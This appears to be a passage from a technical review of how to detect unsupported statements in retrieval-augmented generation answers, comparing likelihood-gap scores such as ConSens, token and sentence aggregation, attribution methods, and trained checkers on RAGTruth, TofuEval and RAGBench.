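The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters as the scorer, a very small model by 2025 standards. The test that compares different answers used data from WikiEval, which Es, James and colleagues (2023) built for *Ragas*, a set of automatic metrics for RAG. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training cutoff of the version of ChatGPT they used. ChatGPT wrote a question about the introduction of each page and answered it twice, once with access to the introduction and once without.

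ConSens averaged 0.83 for answers written with the page and −0.34 for answers written without it. The AUC for separating the two groups was 0.92, with a standard error of about 0.03 because each group had only 50 answers.

Using recent events makes the labels more reliable, because ChatGPT could seldom have learned the right answers in training, and so few of the answers written without the page will happen to agree with the page. The negative average fits this, since it means the page tended to make those answers less probable. Using recent events also leaves out a difficult case for the method, in which a writer answers correctly from memory and the page contains the same answer.

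### Removing the passage behind an answer

For the other two tests, Vankov and colleagues took medical abstracts from a collection that Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman (2023) describe in *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts*. GPT-4o wrote 657 questions, each about two consecutive sentences of an abstract, and answered each one given the whole abstract. ConSens then scored each answer against the full abstract and against a copy without the two sentences. The shortened copy kept the topic and most of the terminology, so a score that depended only on the subject matter would have changed little.

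The average fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the AUC was 0.93. But the scores for the shortened abstracts varied widely, with 90% between −0.63 and 1.0. Some answers thus kept a nearly perfect score without the sentences they were supposedly based on. Another sentence in the abstract may have repeated the fact, or the scorer may have predicted the answer from the topic.

The remaining test imitates RAG. A search program retrieved the three abstracts most similar to each question, and GPT-4o answered using all three, presented in random order. Vankov and colleagues kept the 88% of cases (about 580) in which the search had found the abstract the question came from. They then deleted each of the three abstracts in turn and scored the answer against the other two. Deleting the original abstract gave the lowest score in 89.4% of cases, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The score detected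 whether that abstract was still present with an AUC of 0.88.

The 89.4% is good evidence that the answer's probability depends on the right document, but it does not show that subtracting or dividing by a second pass helps. For a given question and answer, only P_C depends on which abstract is missing, because the pass that produces P_E has no source. Ranking the three versions using only the perplexity from the pass with the source would therefore have given the same order. The pass without a source can affect only the AUC, which compares scores across questions. Vankov and colleagues do not report an AUC for P_C alone, a baseline also missing from the original tests of CoCo and PMI-Faith.

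### When another passage contains the same fact

Deleting a passage tests whether the answer needs that passage. If the same fact appears elsewhere, the answer can still be supported after the deletion. The medical collection has ten abstracts on each of 75 topics, so the search could easily have returned several abstracts that supported the same answer. The score may therefore have been correct in some of the 10.6% of cases where deleting the original abstract did not give the lowest score.

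In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place, then hid the place that the benchmark listed as the evidence. Across four models, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when only that place was hidden but failed when every known copy was hidden. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), and the test measured whether the answer changed, not its probability. Even hiding every copy doesn't show which one the model used.

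A complementary test keeps only the passage in question. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used both tests to choose citations for a statement. Let C be the whole source, E the cited sentences and C∖E the source without them. For a statement r,

drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C∖E)

hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

A large drop means the cited sentences are necessary, and a high hold means they are sufficient. Adding the two cancels log P(r | C), leaving log P(r | E) − log P(r | C∖E). If a fact appears twice, citing one copy produces little drop, but its hold can still be high.

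Chuang and colleagues had a model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement and used these scores to pick one. On questions that require several documents, the citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 64.1 to 66.6 when they chose by drop, to 67.0 when they chose by hold, and to 68.8 when they chose by the sum. The two tests evidently provide partly different information. Vankov and colleagues only removed text, and never scored an answer with just one of the three abstracts present.

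### Comparison with an LLM judge and text similarity

Vankov and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other metrics. One was an LLM judge from Tonic Validate, a commercial toolkit. According to the toolkit's *RAG metrics reference*, the judge lists the main points of an answer, decides whether each can be attributed to the source, and reports the share that can. The other metric was the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the source. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

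| AUC | ConSens | LLM judge | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written with or without the page | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Two sentences removed from an abstract | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| One of three abstracts removed | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

ConSens beat embedding similarity every time, so shared subject matter does not explain its results. Its large lead over the judge when two sentences were missing is harder to interpret. The judge may have been too lenient towards text on the right topic. But if the rest of the abstract repeated the fact, the judge was right to call the answer supported and was wrongly marked down. The ConSens score could still have fallen, because the sentences closest to the answer's wording were gone. The judge did better when the whole abstract was missing, which fits this second explanation because any repetition was removed too. To settle this, people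 would have to read the shortened abstracts and decide which answers they still support.

### Larger scorers

Vankov and colleagues chose a small scorer because they expected it to rely more on the source and less on its memory than a larger one would. They cite Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who tested this in *Context-DPO* using passages with deliberately altered facts. On simple questions, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time, and Llama 2 13B did so 55.3% of the time. This is weak evidence for a scorer with 1 billion parameters, because the smallest open model tested had 7 billion. The test also measured which answer a model wrote, whereas a scorer only assigns probabilities to an existing answer.

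The results with larger Llama models are more direct evidence.

| AUC by size of scorer | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written with or without the page | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Two sentences removed from an abstract | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| One of three abstracts removed | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Vankov and colleagues conclude that performance is largely independent of the scorer. This holds for the first two rows, but in the third the AUC falls with every increase in scorer size. With about 580 questions, the standard error of each value in that row is roughly 0.01, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is unlikely to be due to chance.

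A larger model may be better at working out the answer from the two remaining abstracts, especially if they cover the same topic. Its score would then stay high because those abstracts support the answer, but this would count as a mistake under the label. Greater medical knowledge is another possible explanation, because a model that can predict the answer from memory gains less from the source. This seems less likely because the AUC barely changed in the test with two missing sentences, which used the same set of questions.

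### Labels without human judgments

The labels in all three experiments record how an answer was produced or which text was removed, not whether a person found the answer supported. WikiEval includes human judgments, but its annotators only chose the more faithful answer in each pair, and that answer can still contain unsupported details.

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which Vankov and colleagues build on, distinguishes the sources that cause a model to write a statement from the sources that support it. A removal test detects only the first kind, so if the model misreads a passage, the test still counts that passage as support. The cricket example showed the same weakness in CoCo.

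The experiments also contain few examples of the most common problem in RAG, a mostly supported answer with a detail the model added itself. ChatGPT and GPT-4o may well have added such details even when they had the source, but those answers would still be labeled as grounded. ConSens gives one score for the whole answer, so it could not have identified the unsupported sentence. Tests on single sentences with human labels followed in 2026.

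## 2025: Why the difference shrinks in long and multi-token text

A whole-answer score such as ConSens may cover hundreds of tokens, and the comparison weakens as text gets longer. The earlier tokens of an answer contain information from the source, so the scorer can predict later tokens without seeing the source. Averaging over many tokens also hides a short error among supported words. These problems need different remedies because the earlier tokens change the probabilities themselves, while averaging hides errors only when a detector combines the token scores.

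### A name of four tokens

Suppose a source names a person, and the scorer's tokenizer splits the name into four tokens. The table compares this name with an invented one of the same length, using made-up probabilities.

| Token | Supported name: with source | Without source | PMI | Invented name: with source | Without source | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.40 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
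| Each of the other three | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.65 | | | 0 |
| Mean | | | 1.66 | | | 0 |

Without the source, the scorer is unlikely to predict the first token of the supported name. Few continuations are plausible after that token, so the scorer can easily predict the rest. It can predict the rest of the invented name just as easily after that name's first token.

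The totals still separate the two names clearly, because the chain rule spreads a name's PMI over its tokens without losing any. A detector that judges tokens one at a time has a harder task, because on three of the four tokens the names differ by only 0.09. Noise could easily hide a difference that small. In the David Baker example, adding an irrelevant sentence halved the probability of one word, which changed its log probability by about 0.7.

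The mean also depends on how the tokenizer splits the name. If the supported name were a single token with the same rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.60, its mean would be 6.40 instead of 1.66, even though the source would support it equally well.

The same thing happens over longer distances when an answer repeats a fact. The first "Lyon" in the clinic example had a PMI of 3.40. If the next sentence mentions Lyon again, the scorer may give it a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.80 without, for a PMI of 0.12. The difference also shrinks for repeated errors. If an answer has already placed the clinic in Nice, a second "Nice" is likely in both passes.

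The total amount a source can contribute is also limited. If the probabilities are consistent, the PMI averaged over many source-response pairs cannot exceed the entropy of the sources, however long the responses are. The mean gain per token must therefore eventually fall if responses keep growing while the sources stay the same. Most answers are much shorter than their sources, so repetition probably matters more than this limit in practice.

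*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a similar problem in training, where a model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. The model can predict easy tokens by copying from the part of the answer it has already been given, a shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan named the "Clever Hans cheat" in 2024. As a result, it learns too little about the difficult decision, which comes at an early token. A model that re-scores a text can use the same shortcut because it is also given the earlier tokens.

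### How much nearby text is enough

Researchers had studied the influence of nearby text on predictions before anyone connected it with unsupported answers. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, gave a model only the last c tokens before the word to be predicted, and tried every c from 1 to 1,023. Let P_c be the model's prediction from c tokens and P_max its prediction from all 1,023. The information lost by using the shorter text is

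D(c) = Σ P_max(w) · log ( P_max(w) / P_c(w) )

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The importance of the token c places back is then

importance = D(c − 1) − D(c)

A token scores highly only if it helps predict a later word in a way that the text between them does not. In one example, a barn owl swoops through a dining room window, and a few lines later someone is "mortally afraid of birds". The words about the owl cause some of the largest improvements in the prediction of "birds". If the lines in between had also mentioned an owl, the first mention would have added less. Similarly, once an answer has stated a fact, the source should appear less important for predicting the text that follows.

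On eight English documents, most of the improvement in predictions came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, predictions improved little after 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest to predict from short contexts, and predictions of them kept improving as the context grew. This is encouraging for a detector, because many of the facts readers want to check are names.

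Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked at a much larger scale in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, doubling the context from as little as 2,000 tokens to as much as 64,000. They used six books and three long-context models. Nouns and adjectives gained most from the extra text. As with the four-token name, the first token of a word generally gained more than the later ones, whose probabilities stayed relatively stable.

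Their results are also a reason for caution about small positive scores. Each doubling made 40–55% of the tokens more probable and 35–46% less probable. Longer input also made the models more confident in general, even where their top prediction was wrong. If a source document has the same effect, it could slightly raise the probability of an already likely word without containing any evidence for it.

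Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements in *Short-Context Dominance*. They looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which a model still ranks the correct next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second-ranked token. They hid the earlier text from the model without changing the positions of the remaining tokens, which avoids one of the side effects of deletion that Bouke warns about. In documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in about 75–80% of cases.

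That figure covers only tokens the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it leaves out many difficult words. The earlier text can also affect a prediction without changing the top token. If it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to 0.98, the top prediction is the same but the PMI is 0.67. Vakilian and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, which requires the whole prediction from the shorter text to be close to the one from the full text.

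| Text, and number of final tokens kept | Correct token still predicted | Whole prediction still similar |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports, 96 | 75% | 36% |
| News articles, 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia, 64 | 78% | 32% |

The second column is closer to what PMI measures, because PMI changes with a token's probability even when the top choice stays the same. By that measure, distant text still matters for more than half of the tokens.

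Unlike Hu and colleagues, Vakilian and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the first piece of a word and the later pieces. The two results may not conflict, because the shortest context in the newer experiment was 32 tokens. A later piece that needs only the three tokens before it and a first piece that needs 30 would both be recorded as needing 32.

All three studies concern language modelling in general. They removed the earlier part of a text instead of a separate source document, and they didn't label tokens as supported or unsupported. Their results make it plausible that a model can predict an answer's later words from its earlier ones without the source, but they don't measure how often this happens in RAG.

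### Finding the tokens that need the distant text

Vakilian and colleagues also tested whether a change in probability can identify the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token t in the vocabulary, they computed

shift(t) = P(t | full text) − P(t | last 32 tokens)

after discarding the least likely tokens in each prediction, so that those remaining covered 90% of the probability. The test used questions about stories from a collection called NarrativeQA. The answers were one or two words long, typically a character or a place, and Vakilian and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer without the story. With a threshold between 0.05 and 0.07, the shift picked out more than half of the correct answer tokens, with a false positive rate under 5%.

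The result shows that comparing predictions with and without a long text can find short facts from it. The false positive rate was bound to be low, because it was calculated over every other token in the vocabulary. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 20 tokens can rise by 0.05 at any one position, and a modern vocabulary has tens of thousands. Detecting unsupported text is harder, because it requires telling a supported name from a wrong name that fits the story, such as another character's.

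Another experiment compared the difference of probabilities with the logarithm of their ratio, which is the form PMI takes. It used 5,153 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the broader passage. Each method selected the tokens whose probability had risen by more than a threshold. Depending on the threshold, the difference selected only wrong tokens in 5–14% of passages, and the logarithm did so in 20–34%. Vakilian and colleagues attribute this to tokens with almost no probability. Like the stray word in the "Bank of" example, these tokens can rise by a large ratio and still be poor choices.

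This offers some support for the earlier suggestion that the plain comparison failed on QAGS-CNN/DM because it used logarithms, while CoCo succeeded there with differences of probabilities. The support is indirect because selecting from a whole vocabulary exposes a method to thousands of stray tokens, and a finished summary contains few of them.

### Position within an unsupported span

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) provides evidence about labelled errors. Snel and Oh took RAGTruth's answers from Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, recovered the models' predictions at each token, and grouped the unsupported tokens by their position in each unsupported span. They then tested how well simple signals such as entropy separated each group from supported tokens.

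Entropy and perplexity had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span in all four models, but no signal had an AUC much above 0.5 for later tokens. This matches the drop in average entropy that van der Poel and colleagues found in 2022. When Snel and Oh calculated AUC for each answer separately, the first-token results varied widely.

First tokens are only a small share of the unsupported text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 13,277 unsupported spans in RAGTruth, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4. Only 10.5% consist of a single token. If first tokens have an AUC of 0.80 and later ones have, say, 0.52, the AUC over all tokens in spans of average length is about 0.55. A token-level detector can therefore find the start of many errors and still score poorly overall.

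After an unsupported token, the next one is unsupported 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported token. A detector that has found the start of an error can therefore compensate by treating the tokens that follow as more likely to be unsupported. *CORTEX* smooths its token scores for this reason.

Snel and Oh tested grounding directly, using answers that human annotators had compared with their sources, but every signal came from a single pass, so the result does not directly concern PMI. The comparison may also favour first tokens, because an unsupported span often starts at the beginning of a name or phrase, where predictions tend to be uncertain even in supported text. The supported tokens in the test included all the easily predicted continuations, so part of the 0.8 could come from recognising the beginning of a phrase.

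A more demanding test would compare the first tokens of invented names with only the first tokens of supported names. A second pass should help most here. In the four-token example, the source raises the probability of the supported name's first token from 0.001 to 0.60 and leaves that of the invented name's first token unchanged.

### One wrong number among thirty tokens

Averaging can hide an error even when its token score is clear. Suppose a sentence has 30 tokens, each with a gain of 1.5 from the source. If one of them is a wrong number that scores −2, the mean is

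(29 × 1.5 − 2) / 30 = 1.38

The error lowers the mean by only 0.12, and ordinary differences in vocabulary can change it by more. In an answer of 130 tokens, roughly the average length in RAGTruth, the same error would lower the mean from 1.50 to 1.47. Scoring each sentence separately therefore reduces the dilution but does not remove it.

A single wrong token is an extreme case. If an error has the median length of five tokens, and the first scores −2 and the other four score 0, the mean score of the 30-token sentence falls to 1.18. Longer errors are easier to detect from the average, even though most of their tokens score close to 0.

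The next table compares three ways to combine token scores. A lower value means more suspicion, and only the second text contains an error.

| Text | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens, each at 1.5 | 45.0 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| The same, with one wrong number at −2 | 41.5 | 1.38 | −2.0 |
| 10 tokens, each at 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 30 tokens in everyday words, each at 1.0 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
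| 30 tokens, with one unusual paraphrase at −2.5 | 41.0 | 1.37 | −2.5 |

The sum gives the short sentence the lowest support score simply because it has fewer tokens. This bias can be harmful because longer answers often contain more errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. A sum of positive gains would rate those longer answers as better supported. The strength of the pattern depends on the data. On a mixed collection of tasks, *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reports that length alone had an AUC of only 0.56.

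The mean corrects for length but is most suspicious of the sentence in everyday words, which gain less from the source.

Taking the minimum score detects the wrong number but ranks the paraphrase as worse. If the source uses "physician" and the answer uses "doctor", the source can make "doctor" less probable by making "physician" more probable. Longer text is more likely to contain such a word, which lowers the minimum. In real sentences, many function words have scores near 0 or slightly below, so even a fully supported sentence seldom has a minimum as high as 1.5.

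First-token scoring avoids the easy continuations by counting only the first token of each name, date or number. It gives the supported four-token name 6.40 and the invented one 0. It misses errors that begin correctly, such as "Zac Goldwin" for Zac Goldsmith. If the tokenizer splits this name into "Zac", "Gold" and "win", the source supports the first two tokens and the error is in the third. The minimum token score would probably catch it, because the source makes "smith" much more likely at that point. First-token scoring also needs a way to find where each fact begins, and it doesn't detect errors in a verb or in the relation between two correctly named people.

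### From token scores to spans

Several studies from 2026 look for a compromise between the mean and the minimum. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, score pairs of neighbouring words. They average the token probabilities within each word, average the two words in each pair, and take the lowest pair in the response:

risk = −log ( lowest average of two neighbouring words )

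Averaging makes the score less sensitive to a single improbable word. Two neighbouring words with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.90 have an average of 0.45, while two with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 have an average of 0.015, so the second pair looks far more suspicious.

On 899 RAGTruth responses with human labels, this score had an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.473 for perplexity and 0.428 for the lowest token probability. The gain is large, but 0.587 is still weak, and the other two measures did worse than chance. When Qiao and colleagues instead averaged the same word pairs with a geometric or harmonic mean, which lets one very low value dominate, the AUC fell below 0.39.

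Two of their cases show where the method works and where it fails. An answer about Vietnam and India claimed that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", but according to the passages, India had opposed American involvement. The pair "opposed Indian" put the response in the 99.9th percentile of risk, although its perplexity was in the 39.5th. Another answer gave an oven temperature and baking time for hard-boiled eggs, which the passages did not mention. The instructions were entirely predictable to the model, and the response's risk and perplexity were both in the 1st percentile.

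Averaging within words can hide an improbable first token, the token that Snel and Oh found most informative. If the invented four-token name forms one word, its average probability is still (0.001 + 3 × 0.90) / 4 = 0.68, because the other three tokens are easy to predict.

Shapiro and colleagues trained a small network to combine the scores. It takes the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, in order, and bases its prediction on the 15% of positions where its internal values are largest. On tasks that included reasoning as well as grounding, its F1 was 0.670, compared with 0.430 for the best model given only summary statistics of the same sequence, such as averages. The order and location of uncertain tokens therefore carry information that whole-answer statistics lose. However, the network needs labelled data, in this case about 60,000 responses.

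Restricting the score to the words that carry facts can also help. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), a log-probability score that counted only names, dates and quantities within a span beat the average over the whole output on every group of errors that the authors expected to affect word probabilities. It helped little where the correct answers were names or quantities of about three tokens. In those cases, the length and vocabulary of an answer affected the average more than its correctness did.

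The best results for first tokens come from short answers. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) asked three models factual questions without documents and measured the entropy of the first meaningful token of each answer. This entropy predicted whether the answer was correct with a mean AUC of 0.820. Generating ten more answers and checking how many agreed in meaning reached 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The questions tested what the models remembered, and Gabriel and Wang warn that the results may not carry over to long answers or RAG. The token to measure is less obvious in a paragraph than in a one-name answer, because a paragraph contains many facts, each with its own first token.

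Qiao and colleagues, Shapiro and colleagues, and Gabriel and Wang all use a single pass, but a second one could still help in cases like the egg recipe. The question had already mentioned baking, so the instructions were probably about as predictable without the passages as with them, which would give them a PMI near 0. However, a search for the span with the lowest PMI would also find supported phrases that the scorer could predict without the source. The detector would need a way to skip those phrases, but if it ignored all spans that are very probable without the source, it would skip the egg recipe too.

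## 2026: Scoring single sentences and comparing with trained checkers

Readers can't tell from a low score for a whole answer which sentence to doubt. Bouke therefore computed the likelihood gap for each sentence and tested it against sentence-level labels, most of them from human annotators. He also ran trained checkers on the same sentences and estimated what each method costs. He treats the gap as an established score and claims only the measurements as new.

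### Re-scoring an answer seven times

The detector takes a finished answer and its source passages. It divides the passages into five chunks of whole sentences and re-scores the answer seven times: once with all the chunks, once with none, and once with each chunk removed in turn. It assigns each token to the sentence in which the token starts, so it can average the results by sentence without running the model again.

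The detector computes each sentence's likelihood gap from the first two passes and flags sentences with a low gap. The gap can be calculated without labels, but Bouke uses labelled development data to choose the threshold.

The other five passes measure the effect of single chunks. Let d∖k be the source without chunk k. For a sentence of n tokens, the leave-one-out drop is

drop(k) = (1/n) · Σₜ ( log P(rₜ | d, h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log P(rₜ | d∖k, h, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) )

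Chuang and colleagues used the same quantity, without dividing by n, to choose citations. The detector shows the reader the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most, as a candidate supporting passage.

Bouke also measures how much the scorer's whole prediction changes, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the predictions for the next token before and after a removal, and M is the average of the two, then

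JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P(w) · log ( P(w) / M(w) ) + ½ · Σ Q(w) · log ( Q(w) / M(w) )

where both sums run over every token w in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and log 2 (about 0.69) if they have no token in common. Swapping P and Q leaves it unchanged.

Unlike PMI, the divergence at a position does not depend on which token the answer contains there. In the clinic example, the source raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.02 to 0.60 and lowers that of "Nice" from 0.01 to 0.002. If we treat all other words as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.23 whether the answer names the right city or the wrong one.

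A trained version of the detector uses a simple classifier to combine six measurements: the gap, the largest drop, the mean drop, the mean of the two largest drops, and two divergences, one from removing everything and one from removing a single chunk. Another version adds perplexity and length.

### The test data

| Collection | Text | Labels | Responses | Sentences | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
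| RAGTruth | summaries, answers, descriptions of businesses | human | 600 | 4,191 | 534 |
| TofuEval | summaries of council meetings | human | 884 | 2,415 | 446 |
| RAGBench | answers to questions in six domains | GPT-4 | 598 | 2,951 | 776 |

For *TofuEval* (2024), Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues had professional linguistic annotators judge every sentence of summaries written by five language models. Each summary covers one topic from a long conversation. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) used GPT-4 as the annotator. In the part of the collection with questions about a Jeep manual, GPT-4's labels for whole answers agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

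About 45% of the RAGBench responses in Bouke's sample contain an unsupported sentence, whereas Friel and colleagues report rates of 1–20% for the individual parts of RAGBench. Bouke says he kept the available mix of labels, so he and Friel's team may have interpreted those labels differently.

Answers about the same document share wording and facts, so a classifier trained on some of them could recognise the rest. Bouke therefore put each source document and all its answers in either the development data or the test data. The RAGTruth test data had 1,591 sentences, 213 of them unsupported. His six scorers have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

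### What the second pass adds

The papers on CoCo, PMI-Faith and ConSens did not test the first pass, which includes the source, on its own. Bouke's perplexity baseline provides this test, because it uses the same scorer and tokens with the source in view. On RAGTruth, perplexity had an AUC between 0.597 and 0.666, depending on the scorer, while the gap between the two passes had an AUC between 0.717 and 0.745. The gap had the higher AUC for every scorer, by 0.056 to 0.120. This is the clearest evidence so far that the pass without the source helps to find unsupported text.

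The size of the scorer mattered little. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 0.745 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 0.717.

Some of this success may come from a sentence's position. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *RAGTruth* that unsupported spans are more common towards the end of summaries and answers to questions. Later sentences also tend to have smaller gaps, because the earlier ones have already revealed much of the source. A detector could therefore gain some accuracy just by rating later sentences as more likely to be unsupported. Bouke controls for perplexity and length but not for position.

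The gap was also the best single measurement. With the 14-billion-parameter scorer, the leave-one-out drops had AUCs near 0.71. The two divergences had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.61, no better than perplexity, probably because they ignore which word the answer contains. All six measurements together reached 0.763, so the five extra passes add little to detection.

### Sentences and whole answers

The next table compares each sentence's gap with the average gap over its answer, again using the largest scorer. The lower half ranks answers by whether they contain any unsupported sentence.

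| AUC | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, by their own gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Sentences, by the answer's average gap | 0.690 | 0.668 | 0.535 |
| Answers, by their lowest sentence gap | 0.814 | 0.697 | 0.643 |
| Answers, by their average gap | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.604 |

If every sentence is given its answer's average score, the ranking of sentences is still better than chance on RAGTruth, because half of the sampled answers contain no unsupported sentence and those answers tend to have higher averages. Scoring each sentence separately did better on all three collections, and the differences are statistically significant.

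Scoring a whole answer by its lowest sentence gap reduces the dilution that comes from averaging. The gain was significant on RAGTruth and TofuEval with the largest scorer, but not on RAGBench or with the smaller scorers on RAGTruth. Answer length may explain part of the gain, because an answer with more sentences has more chances to contain a low gap, and Niu and colleagues found more unsupported spans in longer responses. Bouke does not report how well length alone would rank the answers.

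### The weak result on RAGBench

Bouke attributes the 0.603 on RAGBench mainly to model memory. But he never measured which answers the scorer could predict without the passages, and other results suggest that memory is only part of the explanation.

The trained checkers also did badly on RAGBench, with AUCs of about 0.65. They take the passage and the sentence together as input and subtract nothing, so memorized facts should do them little harm. Errors in GPT-4's labels would affect every method, as would Bouke's 1,800-token limit on passages, which cut part of the text in 23.4% of the RAGBench cases. A supported sentence looks unsupported if its evidence was cut.

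The question-and-answer format does not seem to be the problem. On RAGTruth's questions, the version with all the measurements had an AUC of 0.800, its highest of the three tasks, although the differences between tasks are within the margin of error. Unlike RAGBench's prompt, RAGTruth's included an instruction to rely strictly on the passages.

### Finding the supporting passage

Three annotators checked the returned chunks for 120 supported sentences from RAGTruth and judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. In a separate sample of 556 sentences, a language model rated 88.1% of the returned chunks as at least partly supporting the sentence, compared with 16.4% of chunks picked at random from the same source. The extra passes therefore help show a reader where to look. Both checks covered only supported sentences, but the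 detector also returns a chunk for unsupported ones, which might give a careless reader false confidence.

Removing one sentence at a time would locate evidence more precisely, but it requires one model pass per source sentence. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random subsets of sentences instead. It records the statement's probability each time and fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a transformed scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, and each remaining weight is a sentence's score. In one example, 32 passes were enough for a source of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal by testing groups of sentences first or by using a smaller model in place of the full one.

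In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove one sentence at a time and add up the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without it, over the answer's tokens. The sentence with the highest total is the most likely source. This improved accuracy by about 10% on average over earlier methods, including ContextCite. Divergence works better here than in Bouke's detector because attribution compares the effects of removing different sentences on one fixed answer, whereas detection has to tell a right name from a wrong one.

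If every sentence has a divergence below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues prefer to report that the model used none of the passages. They take such scores to mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. Duplicated evidence could also produce low scores, since removing one copy leaves the other in place.

### Trained checkers and an LLM judge

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced the most accurate trained checker in Bouke's comparison. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences combined. It then wrote versions that left out one of the two sentences and so no longer supported the claim. Other examples came from real documents with single sentences removed. The developers combined about 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from a general dataset on logical inference. The resulting models label a sentence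 as supported or unsupported, with no separate label for contradictions. The best of them has 770 million parameters.

The comparison also includes AlignScore, an entailment model that estimates whether one text follows from another.
Another method in the comparison is an LLM judge, a 14-billion-parameter model that answers a question about whether the source supports each sentence. The table gives the best version of each method.

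| AUC for sentences | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Six measurements, perplexity and length | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

Asking the judge directly whether a sentence is supported works far better than comparing the largest scorer's predictions with and without the source, even though the two models have the same number of parameters. This counts against the method, since much of what a model can work out about support is evidently not reflected in the probabilities it assigns to a sentence's words.

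The gap's main advantage over the judge is cost. Bouke estimates the computation per sentence in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations.

| Method | GFLOPs per sentence | AUC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, reading all passages | 717 | 0.831 |
| All measurements, 14-billion-parameter scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| LLM judge | 20,376 | 0.853 |

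The judge needs about 47 times as much computation as the gap that uses the least. MiniCheck needs less than twice as much as that gap and is much more accurate, so saving computation is a weak reason to use the gap where a suitable checker exists. The gap is more attractive when no checker suits the language or subject. This can happen, as FaithCritic's performance collapsed on unfamiliar conversations, but MiniCheck did well on RAGTruth and TofuEval without training on labels from either.

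Bouke then tested whether the six measurements improve the checkers. A classifier combined the measurements with each checker's score, and a control used perplexity and length instead.

| AUC on RAGTruth | Alone | With the six measurements | With perplexity and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one chunk at a time | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.736 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| AlignScore, one chunk at a time | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
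| MiniCheck, one chunk at a time | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.792 |
| MiniCheck, all passages | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.823 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.798 |

Adding the measurements improved the four weaker methods but not the two strongest. With them, the version of MiniCheck that reads one chunk at a time matched the version that reads everything. The measurements may make up for the one-chunk version missing evidence that is spread over several chunks.

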